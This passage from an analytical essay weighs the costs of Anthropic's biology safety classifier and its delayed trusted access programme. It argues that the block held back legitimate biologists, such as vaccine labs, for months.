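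A better measure would compare the number of projects finished by similar laboratories, some with Mythos and others with only the public models. Anthropic could make this comparison by staggering admissions to its life-science programme. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* warns that many delays in drug development come from policy and operational problems. A scientist who designs a molecule ten times faster may still wait as long for a clinical trial.

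### Was the alternative no Fable at all?

The timing supports Anthropic's defence that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company released the revised biology classifier about eight weeks after launch, so waiting for it would have delayed access for everyone, including programmers and lawyers, until August. The June suspension removed almost three of those weeks, but users still gained over a month of access.

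The early launch also helped Anthropic, which had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. The filing gave the company a reason to hurry, but it doesn't change the comparison for users.

The defence is weaker for professional biologists. The block still applied to their work after Anthropic improved the classifier, because the company had decided that dual-use research was too dangerous for the general public, so more engineering time would not necessarily have removed the restriction. To defend it, Anthropic has to show that the block prevents enough harm to justify what researchers lose, which it cannot do by comparing the restriction with a delayed launch.

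Anthropic could also have kept the public block and admitted vetted biologists sooner. In June, it expected some biomedical researchers and companies to join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks", but by September the programme had enrolled only its first participants. Anthropic had also offered scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but the credits did not lift the block on biology. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. A slow start may have been prudent, since vetting scientists is difficult and the company was working with the US government. But a legitimate vaccine laboratory outside the programme would have waited at least three months, much longer than the time Anthropic saved by launching early.
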